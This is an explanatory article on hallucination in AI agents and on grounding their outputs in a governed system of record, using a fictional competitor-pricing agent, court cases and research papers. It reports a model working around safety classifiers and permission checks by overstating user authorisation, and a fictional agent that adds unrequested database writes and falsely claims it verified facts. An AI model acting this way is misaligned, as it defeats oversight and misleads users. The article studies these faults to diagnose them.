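# Hallucinated facts in AI agents, and grounding their outputs in a governed system of record

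## What it means for an agent to invent a fact

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible statements or actions that have no support in the facts or in the material they were given. In a chat window, a false statement often harms only the reader. The harm can spread further with an AI agent, a system in which a language model works in steps, looks things up and acts on the results, because the agent can put a false statement in an email to a customer or in a company database. The usual remedy is grounding, which means making the output depend on identified source data instead of on what the model learned in training.

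In a fictional example, a software firm gives its sales staff an agent that can search the web, read the firm's data on competitors and update its customer database. A salesperson with a meeting the next morning asks the agent for a comparison with a rival, Halden Systems. The firm's data on Halden contains only a legal name, one product and a list price of $40 per seat. The agent still returns a fluent page stating that a larger rival bought Halden last year, that Halden lacks a security certificate and that it charges $55 per seat. In fact, nobody bought Halden, its certificate is in order and the price is $40.

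### Three false statements about Halden

The takeover is an invented relationship. Data about companies consists largely of entities, which are named things such as a company, product or person, and relationships, which are the stated links between them, such as who owns a company or what a product's price is. Errors in relationships tend to spread because a false link can mislead people about both of the things it connects. A salesperson who believes in the takeover may warn a customer that the new parent will soon drop Halden's product, which is false about both companies.

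The certificate is an invented attribute, meaning a false property that the agent has assigned to a single entity. The firm's data has no field for certificates, so it supports neither "we have no certificate on file" nor "there is no certificate", though it is easy to slide from the first claim to the second. Only a list that someone has undertaken to keep complete, such as a register of every certified supplier, would justify concluding that an unlisted supplier is not certified.

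The $55 price in the comparison contradicts the firm's data, which lists $40. This is by far the easiest error to catch, because a few lines of code can compare two numbers. For the takeover and the certificate, the code would have nothing in the data to compare against. Somebody has to decide in advance what the agent may write about things the data does not cover.

### What the agent consists of

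A language model is a program that takes in text, computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds it and repeats. Training on an enormous body of writing sets the numbers inside the program, called parameters, and gives the model a good deal of factual knowledge as well as grammar. The model's memory is what it can state from training alone, which research papers call parametric knowledge. This memory does not include a record of where each fact came from. Because of how developers train and test these models, a price the model learned and a price that merely fits the sentence can look exactly alike.

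To use a database or search the web, the model must output a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and its input. For example, it might request a web search for "Halden Systems pricing" or the competitor entry for Halden. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to compute its next step. After several such rounds, the model writes the comparison. One more tool call saves the $55 in the customer database.

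Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a common way to supply a model with facts. Software fetches relevant documents or records and places them in the model's input before the model answers. RAG is only a means to grounding, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Placing Halden's entry in the input makes the $40 price available, but the model may still write $55. One way to test whether the answer is grounded is to change the price in the source to $45 and ask again. If the answer doesn't change, it didn't depend on the source.

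It also matters which source a price comes from, because most firms have several prices for the same competitor in slide decks, old emails and spreadsheets. A system of record ("the record" for short) is the source that an organisation has declared authoritative for a given kind of fact, such as the payroll system for salaries, the contract archive for what a customer signed or, in this case, the competitor database for list prices. The declaration matters more than the technology, so even a spreadsheet can be a system of record if the organisation has decided that it outranks the other sources, and an expensive data warehouse doesn't qualify without that decision.

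To be worth relying on, the $40 must be governed as well as authoritative. Governed data has a named owner, rules on who may change it, a known origin and a schedule of review. For Halden's price, this might mean a named analyst who owns the field and is the only person allowed to edit it, a link to the price list the figure came from, and a quarterly review.

### Faithful and correct

An output is faithful if it matches the record and correct if it matches the world. To see all four combinations of these properties, suppose the record always lists Halden's price as $40, while the agent's answer and the real price vary.

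| | Halden really charges $40 | Halden really charges $55 |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent writes $40** | Faithful and correct | Faithful but incorrect |
| **The agent writes $55** | Unfaithful and incorrect | Unfaithful but correct |

The top left cell is the aim. In the top right, Halden has raised its price but nobody has updated the record, so the salesperson quotes the wrong price even though the agent did what its builders wanted. The owner of the price field could prevent this error by updating it promptly, but a better model would not help.

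The error from the opening case is at the bottom left. It is a hallucination if nothing in the model's input gave the $55 figure. If the agent read that figure on a web page, it copied someone else's mistake, which is a separate fault and needs a different fix.

People argue most about the bottom right cell. The agent wrote $55 and Halden charges $55, so the answer is good enough for a salesperson who needs only this one price. But if the figure came from the model's memory, nobody can trace it, and the same process may produce a wrong price for the next competitor, stated just as confidently. If it came from Halden's own website that morning, the agent has made a useful discovery that the record is out of date. It should then show the salesperson both figures with their sources and alert the owner of the field. Replacing one figure with the other without saying so would hide the discrepancy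 from the owner, who is the only person who can fix it.

Software can test faithfulness immediately because it has both the output and the record. Testing correctness requires a person or another source of information about the world. Grounding therefore improves faithfulness directly, but it improves correctness only to the extent that the record is right. When the record has no entry, as with the certificate, neither "certified" nor "not certified" is faithful. A faithful agent abstains and reports that the record has nothing on Halden's certificates.

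Writers who don't follow this scheme use "hallucination" in different ways. Some count every unfaithful output, even a true one, while others count every false output, even one copied accurately from a bad source. A published hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### Documented cases

The best-known case of a firm's chatbot contradicting the firm's own rules began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveller could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the journey. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but that page ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied, and spent months trying to get a partial refund. In the small-claims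 decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected both arguments, saying that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The case is poor evidence about language models, because the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and the exchange took place some weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It is still good evidence about grounding, because the chatbot's answer did not depend on the correct rule, even though that rule was one click away.

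A German case involved an invented attribute. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose AI chatbot had described the two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the directors did not hold that title. The clinic's website had never given it to them. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, the site had advertised that other doctors, some of them former employees, held specialist qualifications. The chatbot may have moved the title from those doctors to the directors, but this is a guess. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this ruling and the Canadian one as an early sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site.

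Later that month a Munich court ruled on invented relationships between companies. Google's search engine places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its list of links. Summaries about two Munich publishers described subscription traps and fraudulent schemes. According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), the feature had confused the publishers with other companies that really were shady and invented connections between them. The judgment (LG München I, 2026) forbids Google from repeating a list of claims, including that the publishers have links to those companies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

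Google argued that readers could check the linked sources themselves. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, the court held that an overview reads as a complete answer, and that it contained assertions found nowhere in the pages it cited. Neither German ruling was final when these accounts appeared. Google said it would appeal, and the Hamm court had given leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. For anyone building an agent, the facts of the Munich case matter more than the legal doctrine, because the overviews displayed their sources and still stated a false connection between companies.

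Companies may lose business when an AI system invents facts about them. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River Electric (2025) calls that report false in its complaint, and PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes customers who cancelled contracts after reading similar claims in their search results.

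KPMG's trouble in June 2026 most closely resembles the Halden comparison, because it began with a business document about other companies. The consulting firm had published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025, with case studies of how named organisations use AI. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, checked the report's 45 citations for *Chasing the Hallucinations* and found five accurate. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or fake components but led to real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero judged that, for the 33 citations it could match to a source, 14 of the sources did not support the claim and 7 supported it only in part.

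The KPMG report credited Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, with AI agents that manage household appliances and car charging. The nearest real source is a press release about Verbund's venture arm investing in Qurrent, a Swedish start-up that makes software for commercial and industrial customers. The report turned a real relationship between two companies into a false claim about one of them. The source for the telecoms company KPN refers to human agents, not AI agents.

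GPTZero inferred from the pattern of the errors that an AI tool wrote all this, and it sells the checker that flagged them. But the Financial Times verified the findings, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, and UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report claimed about them. KPMG withdrew the report. In a statement quoted by Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*, the firm pointed to its guidelines, which require people to validate content and verify sources. Apparently nothing in the process enforced those guidelines.

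By then trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found chatbots citing it. An agent with write access can cause the same problem inside a single firm. Once the Halden agent has saved the $55 figure to the customer database, a search the next week may return it as data, and an agent that repeats it will be accurately reporting what it found.

### The order of work

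Repairing the Halden agent takes several kinds of work, and the dependencies between them suggest an order. The firm first has to find out whether the $55 came from the model's memory, a web page or an error between two steps, because each calls for a different fix. Next it has to decide which data is the record and who owns it, because a search can't return an entry that nobody has made. Then it has to make sure that the model receives Halden's entry at the right moment, and not the entry for a company with a similar name.

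Delivering an entry to the model makes the right answer possible, but the model can still give a wrong one. Enforcement limits its opportunities to do so, for instance by having software copy the price straight from its field so that the model never types it. A check before anything leaves the system can catch some of the remaining errors. All of this makes the agent more dependent on the record, so the firm also needs a plan in case Halden raises its price and nobody notices. To find out whether any of it works, the firm needs to test the agent with questions that the record answers and others, like the one about the certificate, that it does not.

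## Why language models invent entities and relationships

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, which produces a base model. During post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding some answers over others. Both stages help explain why the agent wrote $55 for Halden. A pretrained model completes a sentence about a price with a plausible price, whether or not the training text contained the real one. Post-training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests that developers use to compare models give a guess a better score than that answer.

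This two-part explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* later published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The first version of "Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with a test of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the model had learned what a birthday looks like but not Kalai's.

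### From checking statements to writing them

The theory starts from a yes-or-no problem called Is-It-Valid. The theory divides all plausible statements on a subject into a set V of valid statements, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The problem is to decide whether each statement in a quiz is valid, when half the statements come from truthful training text and the other half are errors picked at random.

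A base model can take this quiz without further training, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. The authors turn that probability into an answer with a simple cut-off. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the answer is "valid". Otherwise it is "invalid". Any program that generates text in this way is therefore also a classifier, and its mistakes as a classifier set a minimum for its mistakes as a writer:

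err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model produces an error when it generates text.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid questions that it gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors. Most facts can go wrong in many more ways than they can go right, which makes |V|/|E| small.
- δ (delta) measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text that those statements make up.

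The proof has two cases, one for each way of failing the quiz. In the first, the classifier accepts an error. The model must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz because the errors share half of it equally. Every accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Suppose instead that the classifier rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text, or 15% of the quiz. A well-calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability on statements below the cut-off. Very little of that can go to true statements, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% therefore goes to errors, which is again twice the 15% in the quiz.

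Suppose Halden's price is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100 and the model has learned nothing about it, so it gives each of the 100 possible statements a probability of 1/100. One statement is valid and 99 are errors, so the cut-off is 1/99. Every statement falls below it, so the classifier always answers "invalid" and is wrong about the valid statements, which make up half the quiz. With err_iiv at 0.5 and δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/99, or just under 99%, and the model's real error rate is 99%.

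A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. It puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up little of the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound no longer sets a minimum error rate. Pretraining tends to prevent this. If the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one factor would fit the training text better, and training tends to make such simple corrections.

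The inequality is a theorem that holds for any base model trained on text without errors. Real text contains many errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to make matters worse. The size of δ in practice has to be measured. They reprint a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report in which the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was looser after post-training. The theorem therefore explains where the tendency to invent comes from, but it sets no minimum error rate for the finished assistant that a firm uses.

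### Facts that follow no pattern

The bound matters only where a model does badly on the quiz. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur in the training text. They also rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats it often. But nothing else about a little-known person reveals their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date can only guess.

Kalai and Vempala worked out this case for plain statements in an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The later work adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the answers to other questions.

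If a price never appeared in training, nothing the model learned depends on it, so the proof can treat the price as if it were drawn at random after training ended. The classifier then does no better than chance on the quiz questions about that price. If missing prices account for a fifth of all price questions, they alone bring err_iiv to about a tenth, and the factor of 2 in the bound doubles that to an error rate of about a fifth.

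Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often facts missing from a body of text will come up. For example, a birdwatcher who has made 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species seen only once, can expect about one in five of the next sightings to be of a new species. Applied to training text, the estimate uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only mention of their fact.

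If the training text states software prices 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of a particular price, a base model should get at least about 20% of price questions wrong. The 200 prices matter because they indicate how many other prices never appeared at all. The model may have memorised the 200, so its errors need not fall on them.

With only 1,000 examples, the 20% is an estimate and not a guarantee. The full theorem subtracts an allowance for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For N = 1,000 the allowance is about 2.4, far more than the 20%, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. For 100 million examples it is about 0.015. With 99 possible wrong prices per question, the guaranteed minimum would then be about 16.5%, less δ. The paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than roughly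 the singleton rate, so a much higher minimum could not hold for all calibrated models.

Later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration, according to Kalai and colleagues. But the theory does not cover at least one well-known kind of invention. Books and articles are mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, so their singleton rate should be low. Models are still notorious for inventing references, as in the KPMG case. The authors suggest that the network stores titles badly, and note that a database of titles would be more reliable. A model can therefore get a fact wrong even when the singleton rate is low.

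The paper's examples of one-off facts come from sources such as obituaries and the notes of town meetings. Extending the argument to companies is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A discount that Halden negotiated privately was never in the training text, and a price that changed last month is too recent to be in it. The launch price of a minor product may have appeared in only one press release. A model could not work out any of these figures from the company's name.

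Large software firms often buy smaller ones, and the announcements sound much the same, so a language model can learn the general pattern very well. Which firm bought which is an arbitrary fact that the model can't work out from that pattern. A model that has learned only the pattern can therefore produce an ordinary sentence about an acquisition that never happened.

The certificate needs a different calculation because the only possible answers are "certified" and "not certified". With one valid statement and one error, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the main bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions where the model cannot abstain. With two choices, the model's error rate is at least the classifier's error rate at some cut-off. If the classifier can do no better than a coin flip, the model will be wrong at least half the time.

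### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could in principle remove most of these errors by teaching the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. Such a system could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that only base models have to hallucinate, and that finished assistants still do it because of the way developers score them.

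Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance is worth making. Suppose instead that the instructions ask for an answer only above 75% confidence and deduct 3 points per error. The same 50% guess now earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and abstaining is better. At exactly 75% the two choices tie. For any confidence threshold t, the matching deduction is t/(1 − t). (The 2025 version prints a deduction of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

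"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examines ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations.

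Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule can matter. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show scores for the same answers after deductions that the models had not been told about.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
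| Average score, 1 point off per error | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average score, 3 points off per error | −0.46 | −2.10 |

In the table, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined to answer some questions. When it was instructed to make a best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

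One proposal, called an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in the question. It was tested in February 2026 on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The tests also covered a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Without a stated rule, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61% and Grok's from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. With the rule stated, it improved every model's score at every penalty for errors, including zero. The zero-penalty test used a variant that picks the better of the two answers.

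A sentence in an agent's instructions about the value of abstaining can help, but the models in this experiment still guessed far too often when errors carried large penalties. They were told how much credit they would get for abstaining. Half credit for "I don't know" favours the same choices as deducting one point per error. On that second scale, the half-credit instruction raised the average score of all four models, even without the remedy. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But under the rules that correspond to deductions of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

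The weakest part of the argument is the step from scoring to training. The experiment shows that the usual tests favour models that guess, but not that the tests caused models to guess. Showing that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. GPT-5-mini also fits the theory poorly, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most of SimpleQA, which lowered its accuracy. Developers evidently respond to other things as well. Still, the incentive is real, and years of selecting models by accuracy probably had some effect.

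The authors concede that their proposal has limits. Users seldom state how confident an answer should be, so a test that specifies this is less like ordinary use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for hedged replies such as "I would guess $50", and does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

Other theorists dispute the claim that hallucination is avoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite *Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, as well as work by Kalavasis and others, and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. The database with a calculator doesn't really refute this trade-off, because it avoids errors by answering very few questions. That would be a serious drawback in a general chatbot, but it may be acceptable in an agent that reports competitors'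 prices, since a salesperson is better off with no figure than with an invented one.

Search does not remove the incentive to guess either, because a guess still scores higher than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful. The Halden agent was in this position because the firm's data had no field for the certificate. A model trained to supply an answer would supply one anyway.

### Recognising a name

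The statistical theory treats the model as a black box. Other researchers have looked inside the model for what determines whether it answers or says "I don't know". A model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. A direction is a particular pattern in those numbers. Researchers can measure how strongly a direction is present. They can also add more of it to see how the output changes, which is called steering.

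Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name. They asked two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got everything wrong, and dropped the cases in between.

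The researchers found the directions using sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that break a model's internal numbers down into a few active patterns at a time. Some patterns were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same patterns worked for players, films, cities and songs. The "unknown" pattern was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*. It was also active more often on songs released after the model's training data ended. The clearest patterns were in the middle layers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 had similar ones.

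Steering showed that these directions affect what the model writes. Without steering, the smaller Gemma model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities and answered others. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The unmodified model had declined that question.

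Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. When a model recalls a fact about a known entity, certain components called attention heads, in its later layers, carry information from the name to the position where the answer will appear. These heads draw less information from unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction to the model's representation of a known name had the same effect, so the direction interferes with recall as well as making a refusal more likely.

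The team found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, but the directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to a new response, "I don't know". If so, whether the model gives that response depends on whether the name triggers the signal, and a model can recognize a name without having stored a price for it.

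This is a plausible explanation for Halden. Halden is also a town in Norway, and many software firms have "Systems" in their names. Both words may be familiar enough to weaken the signal that would have made the model decline. Recognizing an entity is also an unreliable sign that the model knows a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known after two correct answers, but a model could easily learn where a company is based and what it makes without learning its price. Models will therefore probably make mistakes about famous competitors too, since their names are familiar but their current prices may not be in the model's memory.

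This explanation has not been established for company data. The study did not test companies, and its models were small by the standards of 2026. The steering added a pattern about twice as large as the numbers already there, and it had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. A firm can run a rough check by turning off the agent's tools and asking for the prices of Halden and of several companies with made-up names. If the model declines to answer only for the made-up names, familiarity is a likely cause. If it gives prices for all of them, it is guessing whether or not the name is familiar.

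### Substituted names and numbers

Some inventions replace a correct detail with a similar one, as when $40 becomes $55. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for internal patterns behind such substitutions in the larger Gemma 2 model. They compared 900 hallucinated and 900 factual answers, half of them about numbers and half about entities. The model's internal values for the two groups were almost indistinguishable in the early layers, then diverged sharply between layers 23 and 35 of 42.

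Within those layers, the team calculated how far each pattern raised the score of the wrong word relative to the right one. They then examined the 50 highest-ranking patterns and singled out four:

- One accompanied answers that gave the year as 1993, whatever the right year was.
- Another went with shifted numbers, such as a year that was four too late or an amount that was 0.2 billion too low.
- A third appeared when the model confused people in the same field, such as Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein.
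- A fourth appeared with swaps between celebrities, such as Tolkien with Rowling or Jobs with Gates.

The paper's evidence is too weak to show that these four patterns cause particular mistakes, although it describes them as driving hallucinations. The researchers picked the four partly because the strongest examples of each were hallucinations, so the selection partly explains the neat match between pattern and error. They also did not report switching a pattern off to see whether the error went away, the kind of test that makes the entity-recognition results more convincing.

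There is stronger evidence that the patterns can serve as warning signs. Chen and colleagues trained a simple detector on 100 of them and measured how often it rated a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a factual one (chance would be 50%). It did so 93% of the time on questions like those in its training data and 80% of the time on a different set of trivia questions. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 84% and 79%, so the detector's advantage fell from 9 percentage points to 1 on unfamiliar questions, and questions about competitor prices would be even less familiar.

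Ferrando and colleagues found a similar result with a single pattern in a smaller Gemma model. The pattern was active before the answer began and separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 73 on the same scale. These models evidently contain some information about a coming error even when they go on to answer. That is encouraging for people who build detectors, but a firm that rents a commercial model over the internet usually has no access to the model's internal numbers. The firm can still control what the model receives, including whether the input contains Halden's entry and whether the instructions allow "not in the record" as a complete answer.

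## Where invention enters an agent's work

A chatbot that answers from memory can invent a fact only in its answer, but an agent's model can also invent one when it plans the work, requests a search, reads the result or reports what it did. To fix the Halden agent, the firm needs to know at which step the $55, the takeover and the missing certificate first appeared. It can usually find out from the log, which records everything the model wrote and everything it received.

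The fictional log below has more faults than most real runs would.

| Step | What the model wrote | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plan: look up Halden, write the comparison, save the key facts in the customer database | Nothing |
| 2 | A request for Halden's entry in the competitor database | Legal name, one product, list price of $40 per seat |
| 3 | A request to a "certificate register" tool | Error: no such tool |
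| 4 | A web search for "Halden Systems acquired by" | No results |
| 5 | A message asking a product manager for comparison slides | A question about how many seats the customer wants |
| 6 | A reply giving the number as about 200 | Slides headed "Offer for 200 seats" |
| 7 | A request to save Halden's price as $55 | Saved |
| 8 | The comparison, with a note that price, ownership and certification have been checked | Nothing |

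The model produced the middle column, while other software and people produced the right-hand one. Every name, number and event in the middle column should therefore come from the salesperson's request or an earlier entry on the right. The $55 that first appears at step 7 comes from neither. The only price any tool had returned was $40, so the $55 came from the model.

In a different log, the $55 might have appeared first on a web page, or in the slides as the firm's own price, in which case the model would have attached a real figure to the wrong company. Finding where a value first appears in the log is often enough to tell these cases apart. This doesn't work for figures the model calculated, such as the yearly cost of 200 seats, because no tool returned them, so somebody has to redo the calculation to check them.

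*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts such faults by whether the agent's action contradicts the task instructions, the history of the run or the agent's current observations, such as a web page or a tool's result. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), sorts them by the stage at which they arise (reasoning, execution, perception, memorisation or communication between agents) and lists eighteen causes. The MIRAGE-Bench scheme is easier to apply to a log, because a reader can compare an action with a piece of text but can't see whether the model went wrong in perception or reasoning.

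Zhang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when an agent clicks a button that isn't on the page, but as an ordinary error when it opens the wrong page because it doesn't know the software.

### From the request to the first tool call

The first fault in the Halden log is easy to overlook: the plan at step 1 includes saving facts in the customer database, although the salesperson asked only for a comparison. In a log, this kind of fault appears as a goal in the plan that was not in the request. The added goal may be a good guess about what salespeople want, but without it, the $55 would have stayed on one page that one person read. Lin and colleagues trace misread goals partly to vague or incomplete requests, and suggest that agents ask the user when a goal is unclear.

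An agent can also invent permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes rare cases from the company's own use. The model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with a few cases in which it launched helper agents with permission checks turned off, these made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Invented permission is easy to trace by checking the log for whether the user gave it.

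At step 3 the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. This does little harm if the software rejects the call and returns an error. But the model may also write the tool's result itself, which is dangerous. The log would then have a certificate status in the middle column and no matching entry on the right, and a salesperson who saw only the finished page could not tell that no lookup had happened.

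In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent or misuse tools when they lack the right one. They chose 296 tools, wrote questions that each required one of them, and withheld that tool. In one setting the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or correctly declined.

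The main experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on tool-use tasks. One had to write out its reasoning before each tool call, and the other called tools directly. They also tested newer Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can turn on or off.

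| Model | Hallucination rate with no tools | Hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before the extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

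Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise in invented tools is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. Hallucination also rose when they trained the model on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools. The model's score on one standard test of instruction-following fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8, so the rise was not simply due to the model becoming worse at following instructions.

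This comparison is imperfect because the two training methods used the same data and reward but did not teach the model equally well. Its score on the tool-use tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.28 with direct calls and to 0.45 with thinking. The thinking version had learned much more about earning rewards by calling tools, which may explain some of its tendency to call tools that weren't there.

The Qwen3 results suggest that the problem depends heavily on the model. With no tools available, the 8B model's rate was 4.1% (12 questions) without thinking and 5.4% (16 questions) with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The much higher rates with an irrelevant tool are harder to interpret because the questions in that setting described a task without naming the tool it needed, whereas those in the no-tool setting named the missing tool. The prompt for reasoning models also instructed them to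 think and then call functions, which does little to encourage a model to decline.

Still, the setting with an irrelevant tool is closer to the Halden agent's situation, since the agent has web search at every step, whether or not it can answer the question. Telling the agent not to invent tools may not help much either. An instruction to use only the tools provided lowered the thinking version's rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered it to 55.8%, but the score on the tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

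### Details inside a tool call

A call to a real tool can contain an invented detail. At step 4, the model searched for "Halden Systems acquired by", although there was no earlier sign of a takeover in the log. The invented relationship first appears in this search, four steps before the salesperson reads about it. The search happened to return nothing, but a search engine that always returns something might have offered an article about another company's takeover, which the model could have read as confirmation. A search for "Halden Systems ownership" would have been less risky.

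The $55 at step 7 is worse, because no error message follows. The database can reject a word in a number field or a price below zero, but it accepts any plausible price, 55 as readily as 40. The only sign in the log is that the price in the request differs from the one returned at step 2.

A detail in a tool call may be wrong long before the agent makes the call. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent mixed up the regions labelled X, Y and Z in its first step. The agent carried the mistake into the parameters of a Python tool, which led to a wrong final answer. A check on the Python call alone would probably have missed the mistake, because the call was consistent with the agent's plan.

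### Empty and failed results

At step 4 the search tool returned "no results", which shows only that one search found nothing, not whether Halden was taken over. The error at step 3 shows even less, because no lookup took place. Yet the agent wrote in the finished comparison that a larger rival bought Halden and that Halden has no certificate. In the log, this fault appears as a confident claim whose only related entry on the right is empty or an error.

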